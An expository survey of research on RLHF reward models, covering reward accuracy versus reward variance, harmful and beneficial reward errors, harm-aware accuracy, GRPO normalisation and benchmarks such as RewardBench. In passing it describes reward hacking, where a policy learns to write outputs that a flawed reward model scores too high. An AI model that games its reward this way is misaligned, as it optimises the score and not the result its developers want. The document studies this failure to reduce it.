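In Wen and colleagues' experiments, more accurate reward models usually produced better policies. But *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Razin and colleagues later offered the explanation that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores the outputs that the policy writes.

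### Moderate accuracy and better policies

Chen and colleagues trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from a dataset called QA-FEEDBACK. They judged relevance, factuality and completeness separately, with reward models built on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. Training these for anything from a few steps to several thousand gave a range of classification accuracies. They then trained policies with PPO, stopped any run whose KL divergence passed a limit, and scored the results with a separate evaluator for each task:

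| Task | Accuracy of reward models tested | Accuracy of evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The evaluators are weak oracles. Each is less than one point more accurate than the best reward model tested, and the relevance evaluator is wrong about three times in ten, so differences between good policies may reflect its mistakes. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the highest score. If ten reward models were equally good, the most accurate one would produce the highest score only one time in ten. Finding the highest score with a less accurate model is therefore weak evidence that accuracy does harm.

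They suspected that highly accurate reward models led to overfitting, but left that to future work. On relevance and completeness, the best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but on factuality its rewards were less variable. They acknowledged that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

Later results don't support a general rule that accuracy is harmful. On reasoning tasks, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards based on the correct answer consistently gave the largest improvements. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the largest gave the best policy on a chat benchmark. However, a higher score on RewardBench did not always mean a better policy.

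### Why low reward variance slows training

For a prompt x and a policy π, let r̄(x) be the average reward of the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as

Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over outputs y drawn from π

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled independently from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because outputs that the policy rarely writes contribute little to the average.

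The effect on training is easiest to see with a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every output. The probability of an output is proportional to e raised to its logit. Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

An output's logit therefore barely moves if its reward is close to the average or if the policy seldom produces it. The length of the whole gradient is the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms, which is at most √Var(r) because π(y|x)² is never larger than π(y|x). At the start of training, the oracle's average score then rises at a rate of at most √Var(r) · √Var(g), where g is the oracle's score. If the reward model's scores have almost no spread, this rate is almost zero, however well the model ranks the outputs.

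A small gradient could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance. For a language model that writes token by token, the time needed to raise the average of any reward function, including the oracle, by a fixed amount is at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with outputs from the starting policy. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For a tabular policy, the exponent is 1/2, so the same cut makes the minimum time about 32 times as long.

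This is an upper limit on speed, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for basic policy gradient, showing that the expected improvement in the training reward is at least proportional to the variance. This bound does not apply to the oracle reward if the two rewards disagree.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose a policy writes three outputs equally often and almost never writes a fourth, which is gibberish. The oracle ranks them A, B, C, D, and two reward models agree with it completely:

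| Output | Starting probability | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 1 | 0.010 |
| B | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| C | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. The reward variance is 0.167 for the wide model and 0.0000167 for the narrow one. With the wide model, one exact gradient step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.167 and its probability from 33.3% to 39.0%. With the narrow model, the same step raises the logit by 0.00167 and the probability to only 33.4%. Reaching 39.0% with the narrow model takes about 100 steps.

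With a KL penalty, training for more steps would not be enough, because small reward gaps also keep the optimal policy close to the starting one. At β = 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the optimal policy under the narrow model writes A only 1.22 times as often as C.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so, as Razin and colleagues prove, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

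### Accuracy does not determine speed

Razin and colleagues also construct two reward models for any starting policy and almost any two accuracies. They prove that training with the first takes arbitrarily long to raise the oracle's score by a given amount, while training with the second does so quickly. This holds even when the first has an accuracy of 100% and the second has an accuracy close to zero.

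In this extreme case, the fast reward model scores one good output far above the rest and ranks every pair of the other outputs incorrectly. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%. The policy still improves quickly because it only has to learn to write the one good output.

The guarantee of speed is weak because the upper limit on training time is proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of the good output, and that probability is tiny for any single long text. The proof also treats every output separately, whereas a neural network that learns to write one good answer becomes more likely to write similar ones. The theorem shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how quickly a reward model teaches, but it doesn't show that accurate reward models tend to teach slowly.

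A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose one reward model gives +1 to a good output y and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for a different good output y′. If a policy writes y 10% of the time and y′ once in a million, the variance is 0.36 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second. If those probabilities are swapped, the second reward model is better for training, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right in both cases.

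### The experiment with six reward models

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the oracle. They used its scores to relabel the training data of UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked answers, and set aside 80% of that data for training reward models. The policy was Pythia-2.8B after supervised training.

Five reward models started from that same supervised model and differed in their training pairs. The starting policy wrote the answers and the oracle labelled them (on-policy pairs) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but made the rewards nearly flat on those prompts.

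Razin and colleagues then put all the rewards on a common scale. They sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, subtracted each reward model's mean and divided by its standard deviation over all 5,000 outputs:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
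| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On this scale the total variance over the 5,000 outputs is 1, so the variance column is roughly the share that comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't learn from. Only about a quarter of the oracle's variance is useful to the policy, compared with 63% for the reward model trained entirely on on-policy pairs.

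Training used RLOO with two outputs per prompt, so it compared each output's reward with the other's. The flat reward model raised the oracle's score much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the oracle's score faster than training on the oracle itself. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward's higher variance.

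After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in oracle score, compared with −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both on-policy and off-policy pairs, had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

### How much the correlations establish

These figures come from only six reward models. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.834, and from about −0.89 to 0.69 for the correlation of −0.283.

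The results also depend heavily on the flat model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, calculated from the table, so accuracy predicts results for those five as well as variance does. Only the flat model separates the two. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations for accuracy depend on including it and that other sets of reward models can give a different result.

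They repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B under several conditions. The table gives Pearson correlations after one epoch:

| Setting | Variance and gain in learned reward | Variance and oracle gain | On-policy accuracy and oracle gain | Combined measure and oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
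| Pythia-1B, different oracle | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance predicted the rise in the learned reward well in most settings. This is partly arithmetic, since a reward model that gives outputs widely spread scores also shows a larger gain for the same change in the policy. The correlation between variance and the gain in oracle reward was much lower in every repeat than in the main experiment.

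In the third row, even the combined measure reached only 0.286. Razin and colleagues suggest that variance was less informative there because the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755. Another possible reason for the low value is that some errors do more harm than others, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) later proved.

The last row used a different normalisation, which divided each reward model's rewards by the square root of their average variance within prompts, so every reward model had the same average variance during training. On-policy accuracy then predicted the oracle's gain better than the original variance did.

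### On-policy data and longer training

The reward model trained without on-policy data has the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models, at 76.2%, but the lowest accuracy on the policy's own outputs, at 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile taught poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in testing on the starting policy's outputs.

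Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the trade-off between on-policy and off-policy accuracy. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy prompts with UltraFeedback pairs lowered on-policy accuracy by 0.4 points and raised off-policy accuracy by 10.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. When a policy was trained on a learned reward, its oracle score levelled off sooner than when it was trained on the oracle itself, and could eventually fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given oracle score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The advantage of a less accurate reward model with more widely spread rewards is therefore limited to short training runs, which are common in practice because developers want to avoid overoptimisation.

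### Different starting policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies on each of four public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the oracle. Their RewardBench scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. The table shows the gain in oracle score after two epochs, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies that had supervised training on UltraFeedback:

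| Starting policy | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

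The three smallest policies each had a different best teacher, although GRM-Gemma's lead over RM-Tulu on Pythia-1B is within the variation between runs. GRM-Llama was the best teacher for all three larger policies, so the dependence on the starting policy is clearest among the small models.

High reward variance alone does not make a reward model effective. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and its own reward rose the most in training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of on-policy pairs correctly, and it never produced the largest gain in oracle score.

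### Whether normalising rewards removes the problem

Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies their variance by c², but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this did not change their results. They point out that scaling up a tiny gradient also scales up the noise in its estimate. Another likely reason is that their optimiser, Adam, adapts its step size to the gradient's typical size, which largely cancels a constant factor. Neither fact helps when rewards are flat on some prompts but not on others.

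GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. It samples a group of outputs and gives each one an advantage, the number that decides how far training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group contains A, B and C from the earlier example, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 under both reward models, so the policy learns exactly as fast from the narrow model as from the wide one. In a group of two, the advantages are equal and opposite whatever the size of the gap between the rewards, so only the order matters, which is what on-policy pairwise accuracy measures.

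Variance can also be low because nearly all outputs get the same reward and only a rare one differs, as in the proof about starting policies. Normalisation helps less in that case. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works this out for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)) and p is the share of correct answers. The size of the update is proportional to σ² without normalisation and to σ with it. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the update therefore shrinks by a factor of 25 without normalisation and 5 with it. At 1%, a group of eight answers also has a 92% chance of containing no correct one, in which case every advantage is zero.

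Normalisation also enlarges reward differences that are only noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as the true value plus noise. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true differences, it accounts for 90% of the variance in the advantages, yet GRPO gives that prompt as much weight as one with reliable rewards. In the paper's experiments, removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with noisy learned rewards and made little difference with exact ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

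Common image reward models give almost equal scores to different images for the same prompt. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that dividing by such a small spread in scores makes a policy optimize for trivial differences, so scores rise while image quality falls. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines language model agents that earn a small extra reward on top of the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group fails, the extra reward can account for most of the differences in reward between attempts, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size. Reducing the extra reward's coefficient has no effect, because the division cancels it.

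The benefit of normalisation also varies with the model. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that normalising by prompt improved mathematical training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. Its theory predicts a gain only when variance differs widely between prompts.

GRPO's normalisation can magnify a reward model's ranking errors. A perfectly accurate reward model makes none, so GRPO should remove much of the flat model's disadvantage in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but they report GRPO runs only for the four public reward models. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma and GRM-Llama both had an on-policy accuracy of 70.0%, yet the oracle's score rose by 0.131 with GRM-Gemma and 0.067 with GRM-Llama. Neither accuracy nor variance explains the difference, since GRM-Llama had the higher variance.

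### Later tests of the variance claim

*p1* (2026) tested a related prediction on system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a task. A policy learned to write these prompts for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Across ten problems, the improvement in training reward rose linearly with the variance in average reward between system prompts. The policy improved when trained on a single problem with enough variance, but not when trained on the whole AIME 2024 set. This supports the link between variance and speed, but the reward came from solving the problems, so the experiment could not show what happens when a learned reward and the oracle disagree.

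Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to raise reward variance directly. For each group of outputs, their method replaces the rewards with new ones that have the largest possible variance while keeping the same average, staying within fixed limits and never reversing the original order. The new rewards take at most three different values. For example, if four equally likely outputs had rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the limits were 0 and 1, their new rewards would be 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.

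Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with GRPO on two of the public reward models from Razin and colleagues' experiment, using eight outputs per prompt and ArmoRM as the oracle. Over four runs per setting, the adjusted rewards gave clearly higher oracle scores after the same number of steps. They take this as confirmation that higher variance speeds up training.

However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the adjustment. In the four-output example, the reward variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075, but the variance of the advantages stays at 1. The advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. The faster training must come from this new spacing, which separates better outputs from worse ones more sharply and removes some distinctions among the better outputs and among the worse ones.

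## Thirteen public reward models and the errors that do no harm

Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. In April 2026 Shang and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the reward variance results, asked which errors slow policy gradient down. They found that some errors make no difference and others speed up learning. They used this finding to build a new measure of accuracy, which they tested on thirteen public reward models.

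### Three kinds of error

Since policy gradient moves a tabular policy's logits in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), the effect of a wrong reward depends on how often the policy writes the output and on whether the reward lies above the policy's average. Let y\* be the output that the oracle scores highest. Shang and colleagues distinguish:

- **Harmful errors.** If a bad output gets a higher reward than y\*, the policy can learn to write it, which is reward hacking. A bad output can also do harm with a reward between the starting average and that of y\*, if the policy starts out writing it more often than y\*. The policy then lingers on it.
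- **Benign errors.** If the wrong reward lies below the starting average, training usually pushes the output down anyway, so its exact value matters little. The exception is y\* itself, which the policy ought to learn. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never writes are also benign.
- **Beneficial errors.** A mediocre output is one that the oracle scores above the starting average but below y\*. If the policy starts out writing it more often than y\*, scoring it too low can speed up learning.

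The proofs use three main simplifications. There is only one prompt. The policy is a linear softmax, in which each output has a fixed vector of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The gradients are exact averages over all outputs, whereas real training estimates them from a few samples. If no two outputs share features and every feature vector has length 1, the linear softmax behaves like the tabular policy.

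### Why a mediocre output can trap the policy

The paper's main example has five possible outputs. The oracle scores the best one 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the three bad ones −1. In the hardest version, the policy initially writes the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average score starts at 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.

If the reward equals the oracle's score, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre output's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the best output becomes rarer even though it has the highest reward. Once the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's reward is still 0.2 above that average, but the policy produces it so rarely that its logit hardly moves and the policy stalls.

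Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, so the best output's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre output's falls at 0.05. Following both cases forward with the paper's learning rate of 0.1 gives roughly these results:

| Steps | Best output's share, correct reward | Average oracle score, correct reward | Best output's share, wrong reward | Average oracle score, wrong reward |
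|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0 | 5% | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.6 | 12% | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.9% | 0.8 | 95% | 0.9 |

The error helps only if training goes on long enough. For about the first 120 steps, training on the correct reward gives the higher oracle score, because moving to the mediocre output improves the score quickly.

Initial reward variance does not explain the difference, since it is higher with the correct reward (0.82) than with the wrong one (0.19). With the correct reward, the variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

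The main theorem bounds the time needed to reach an oracle score above that of the mediocre output. If p is the starting probability of the best output, this time is at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and at most a constant times 1/p with the wrong one. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as p shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows much more slowly. Making p a million times smaller raises that ratio only about threefold.

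The theorem's assumptions are also narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The example is far outside this range but still stalls, so the effect seems to be more general than the proof. Shang and colleagues saw the same stall when they estimated the gradients from samples.

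Shared features can change this conclusion. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, so the stall lasts longer and can be permanent. If their features are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre output helps the policy find the best one. Scoring the mediocre output low is then harmful, and the policy may never produce the best output more often than the mediocre one. Such similarity could well be common in language models, where a mediocre answer is often a rougher version of a good one.

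### Stalls in neural networks

Shang and colleagues also looked for stalls in real language models. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Under the oracle, a response was correct only if it met both. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained using GRPO with half a point for each constraint, it learned only the easier one. With a reward only for meeting both, it could learn both, but in about half the runs it learned neither, because it first had to produce some fully correct responses by chance. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work.

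In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem while teaching models to give up instead of guessing. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as answering "I don't know". In a maze task with c = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO produced a policy that always took the fallback within a few gradient steps. RLOO did this at every value of c from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the fallback almost disappeared. The collapse also occurred with language models in mathematics and Minesweeper.

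Scoring the mediocre output low would not help here, because the developers want the model to use the fallback when it cannot succeed. Arora and colleagues changed the objective to

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

The logarithm gets steeper as success becomes rarer, so the gradient no longer vanishes when the policy always falls back. In Minesweeper with c = 0.5, this gave 77.4% success and 6.0% errors, whereas RLOO had no successes. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the objective but change the update, weighting each output by its advantage times how surprising it is under the policy. The training algorithm therefore also affects whether a mediocre reward traps a policy.

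### Harm-aware accuracy

A developer usually knows only which of two outputs people prefer, so most errors cannot be sorted into the three kinds. But it is possible to check whether the rejected output's reward lies below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues define

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs with r(x, y⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), r̄(x)}

Here y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r̄(x) is the average reward of outputs sampled from the starting policy, with ten samples per prompt in the experiments. Ordinary accuracy is defined the same way, but without r̄(x). If a prompt has several rejected outputs, y⁻ is the one with the highest reward.

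Five invented pairs show the difference:

| Pair | Reward of preferred output | Reward of rejected output | Policy's average reward | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | right | right |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | right | right |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | wrong | forgiven |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | wrong | wrong |

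Ordinary accuracy is 2/5 (40%), and harm-aware accuracy is 3/5 (60%). Pair 3 gets credit because −0.2 is below the policy's average of 0.5.

Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy. If another policy's average were one point lower on every prompt, pair 3 would count as wrong and accuracy would fall to 40%. If it were one point higher, pairs 4 and 5 would no longer count as wrong either, and accuracy would rise to 100%. Even then, the reward model would not necessarily be good for training. In pair 5 the preferred output would also score below average, so training would discourage it even if it were excellent. The theory makes an exception for the best output, but a formula based only on rankings cannot detect that case.

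Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write. This did not consistently help.

### The test on four language models

They trained four small language models against each of thirteen reward models, three times per combination, for 156 runs. Training used RLOO with four sampled outputs per prompt, a light KL penalty, and two passes over about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM was the oracle used to relabel the pairs and score the trained policies. They measured both kinds of accuracy on 500 of the training prompts.

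Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in oracle score better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Spearman correlations calculated from the appendix, to one decimal place, show where the improvement came from:

| Language model | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
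|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Only the two Llama models clearly benefited from harm-aware accuracy. For Qwen, the two measures rank the thirteen reward models identically, because harm-aware accuracy treated at most two of the 500 pairs as harmless errors for any reward model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction tuning, so its own outputs probably scored too low for many rejected outputs to fall below them. With only thirteen reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 is also wide, from about −0.2 to 0.8.

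Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was a much worse predictor of a reward model's usefulness. For OLMo, it ranked the reward models in nearly the reverse order. Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should test reward models on prompts similar to those they will use in training.

They also calculated regret, here the percentage of the largest available gain that a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model:

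| Language model | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The two zeros depend on very few pairs. For the larger Llama model, the winning reward model, GRM-Llama, had a harm-aware accuracy of 93.0% and the runner-up had 92.6%, a difference of two pairs in 500.

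Neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failure, that of internlm2-1.8b-reward. This reward model lowered the smaller Llama model's oracle score by 1.95, while each of the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. It also lowered Qwen's score by 0.97, while the others raised it by at least 2, yet it gave OLMo the largest gain of all. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest, and its harm-aware accuracy for the smaller Llama model was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that worked well. Its 46.7% on RewardBench 2 might have been a warning, but RM-Gemma-2B scored only 38.7% there and was among the three best reward models for three of the four language models.

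### A second oracle and a GPT judge

Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama model with a different oracle, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation with the gain rose to about 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the thirteen reward models belonged to the same Skywork family as the oracle and produced the five largest gains, so part of the high correlation may reflect their similarity to the oracle. When the oracle was again ArmoRM but the prompts came from another dataset, WildChat, the correlations were about −0.3 and −0.2. Harm-aware accuracy had the higher correlation in both checks, but the correlations varied far more with the oracle and the data than with the choice of measure.

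In another check, a GPT model compared each trained policy's outputs with those of the starting policy. For the smaller Llama model, the win rate had a correlation of about 0.5 with harm-aware accuracy and zero with ordinary accuracy. For the other three language models, the two measures performed about equally. The comparisons confirmed the failures of internlm2-1.8b-reward, whose policies won only 0.9% of the time for the smaller Llama model and 19.1% for Qwen. The other twelve reward models produced win rates between 69.5% and 75.5% for the smaller Llama model. Each rate came from a single run and 500 prompts, with a standard error of about two percentage points, so their order is uncertain.

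### When a harmless error becomes harmful

Whether an error is benign depends on the starting policy. Developers use the same public reward model to train many policies, and an output that scores below a strong policy's average may score above a weak one's. The opposite results of internlm2-1.8b-reward on OLMo and Llama fit this objection, although the experiment did not trace them to particular errors.

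Whether an error is harmful can also change during training. Under exact gradients the average reward never falls, so an output that starts below the average stays below it. Errors on rare outputs are less safe, because training can make those outputs common. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors have almost no effect for a limited time, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of training steps. Suppose the wrong rewards are off by up to one point, the feature lists have length 1, and the resulting policy may differ from the correctly trained one by at most 1% in total probability. At a learning rate of 0.1, the affected outputs must have a combined starting probability below about one in a million for the guarantee to cover 10 steps, and below one in 24 billion for 20 steps. These are sufficient conditions, so real training may tolerate much higher starting probabilities.

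Sometimes a reward's errors do not get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote in each training run. The gap between the two stayed flat throughout.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that when a model trains on many prompts, a wrong label matters only if the errors across a batch push the shared parameters in the same direction. In its measurements on five models, the errors mostly did not. An error that would be harmful for one prompt may therefore have little effect in a varied batch, while a bias that recurs across prompts keeps its full effect. The paper's training runs used only one model, from a family that improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

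No independent test of harm-aware accuracy seems to have appeared by December 2026, but two later studies are relevant to the idea behind it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the oracle more often at every size, yet the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The policies were trained with an online form of direct preference optimisation, which the theory of beneficial errors does not cover. When a different judge compared outputs from the two groups of policies, it preferred the output of the policy trained by a direct judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

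*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) studied agents that practise in a simulated environment, where the simulator sometimes records a failure as a success (a false success) or a success as a failure (a false failure). Without reward corrections, the agents succeeded 45.0% of the time. Correcting only the false successes in half of the training groups raised this to 60.5%, and correcting only the false failures raised it to 52.5%. Correcting both gave 55.0%, so the false failures may have done little harm once the false successes were gone, though a difference of this size could be noise. False successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures in these experiments, but in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, false failures outnumbered false successes 97 to 45. The paper therefore recommends checking for both.

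## Public benchmarks and the models trained from their winners

Looking up a reward model's score on a public benchmark takes much less work than measuring its harm-aware accuracy, because somebody else has already collected the prompts, outputs and reference labels. Three such benchmarks are RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and RewardBench 2. The PPE and RewardBench 2 papers also tested whether reward models with higher scores led to better outputs.

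### Where the reference labels come from

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad output chosen so that there is a clear reason to prefer the good one. The Chat section mostly compares a strong language model's answer with a weaker model's. In much of Chat Hard, the bad answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different question. In the Safety section, the good output either refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and human-written mathematics solutions with wrong ones from a language model.

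The final score is a weighted average of the accuracy in these four sections and the average accuracy on four older preference datasets, which get half the weight of a section. For ArmoRM, the best reward model in the original paper, this gives

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that uses human votes and checkable answers. The votes are on 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They came from 6,120 people and covered 20 language models.

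The part with checkable answers has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single language model, so a reward model cannot score well by recognising which model wrote an answer. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

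They calculated twelve metrics, seven from the votes and five from the checkable answers:

- **Votes:** pairwise accuracy without ties, three correlations between the reward model's and the voters' comparisons of the 20 language models, and three measures of how confident and well calibrated those comparisons are.
- **Checkable answers:** pairwise accuracy, AUC, and three summaries of best-of-n as n rises from 1 to 32. These are the highest score reached, the final score, and the average squared gap from the best available answer.

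RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones. The source of the labels varies by domain. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, and the team verified every mathematics item by hand after a majority vote among language models. For factual accuracy, the label depends on GPT-4o and Claude agreeing, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with those models.

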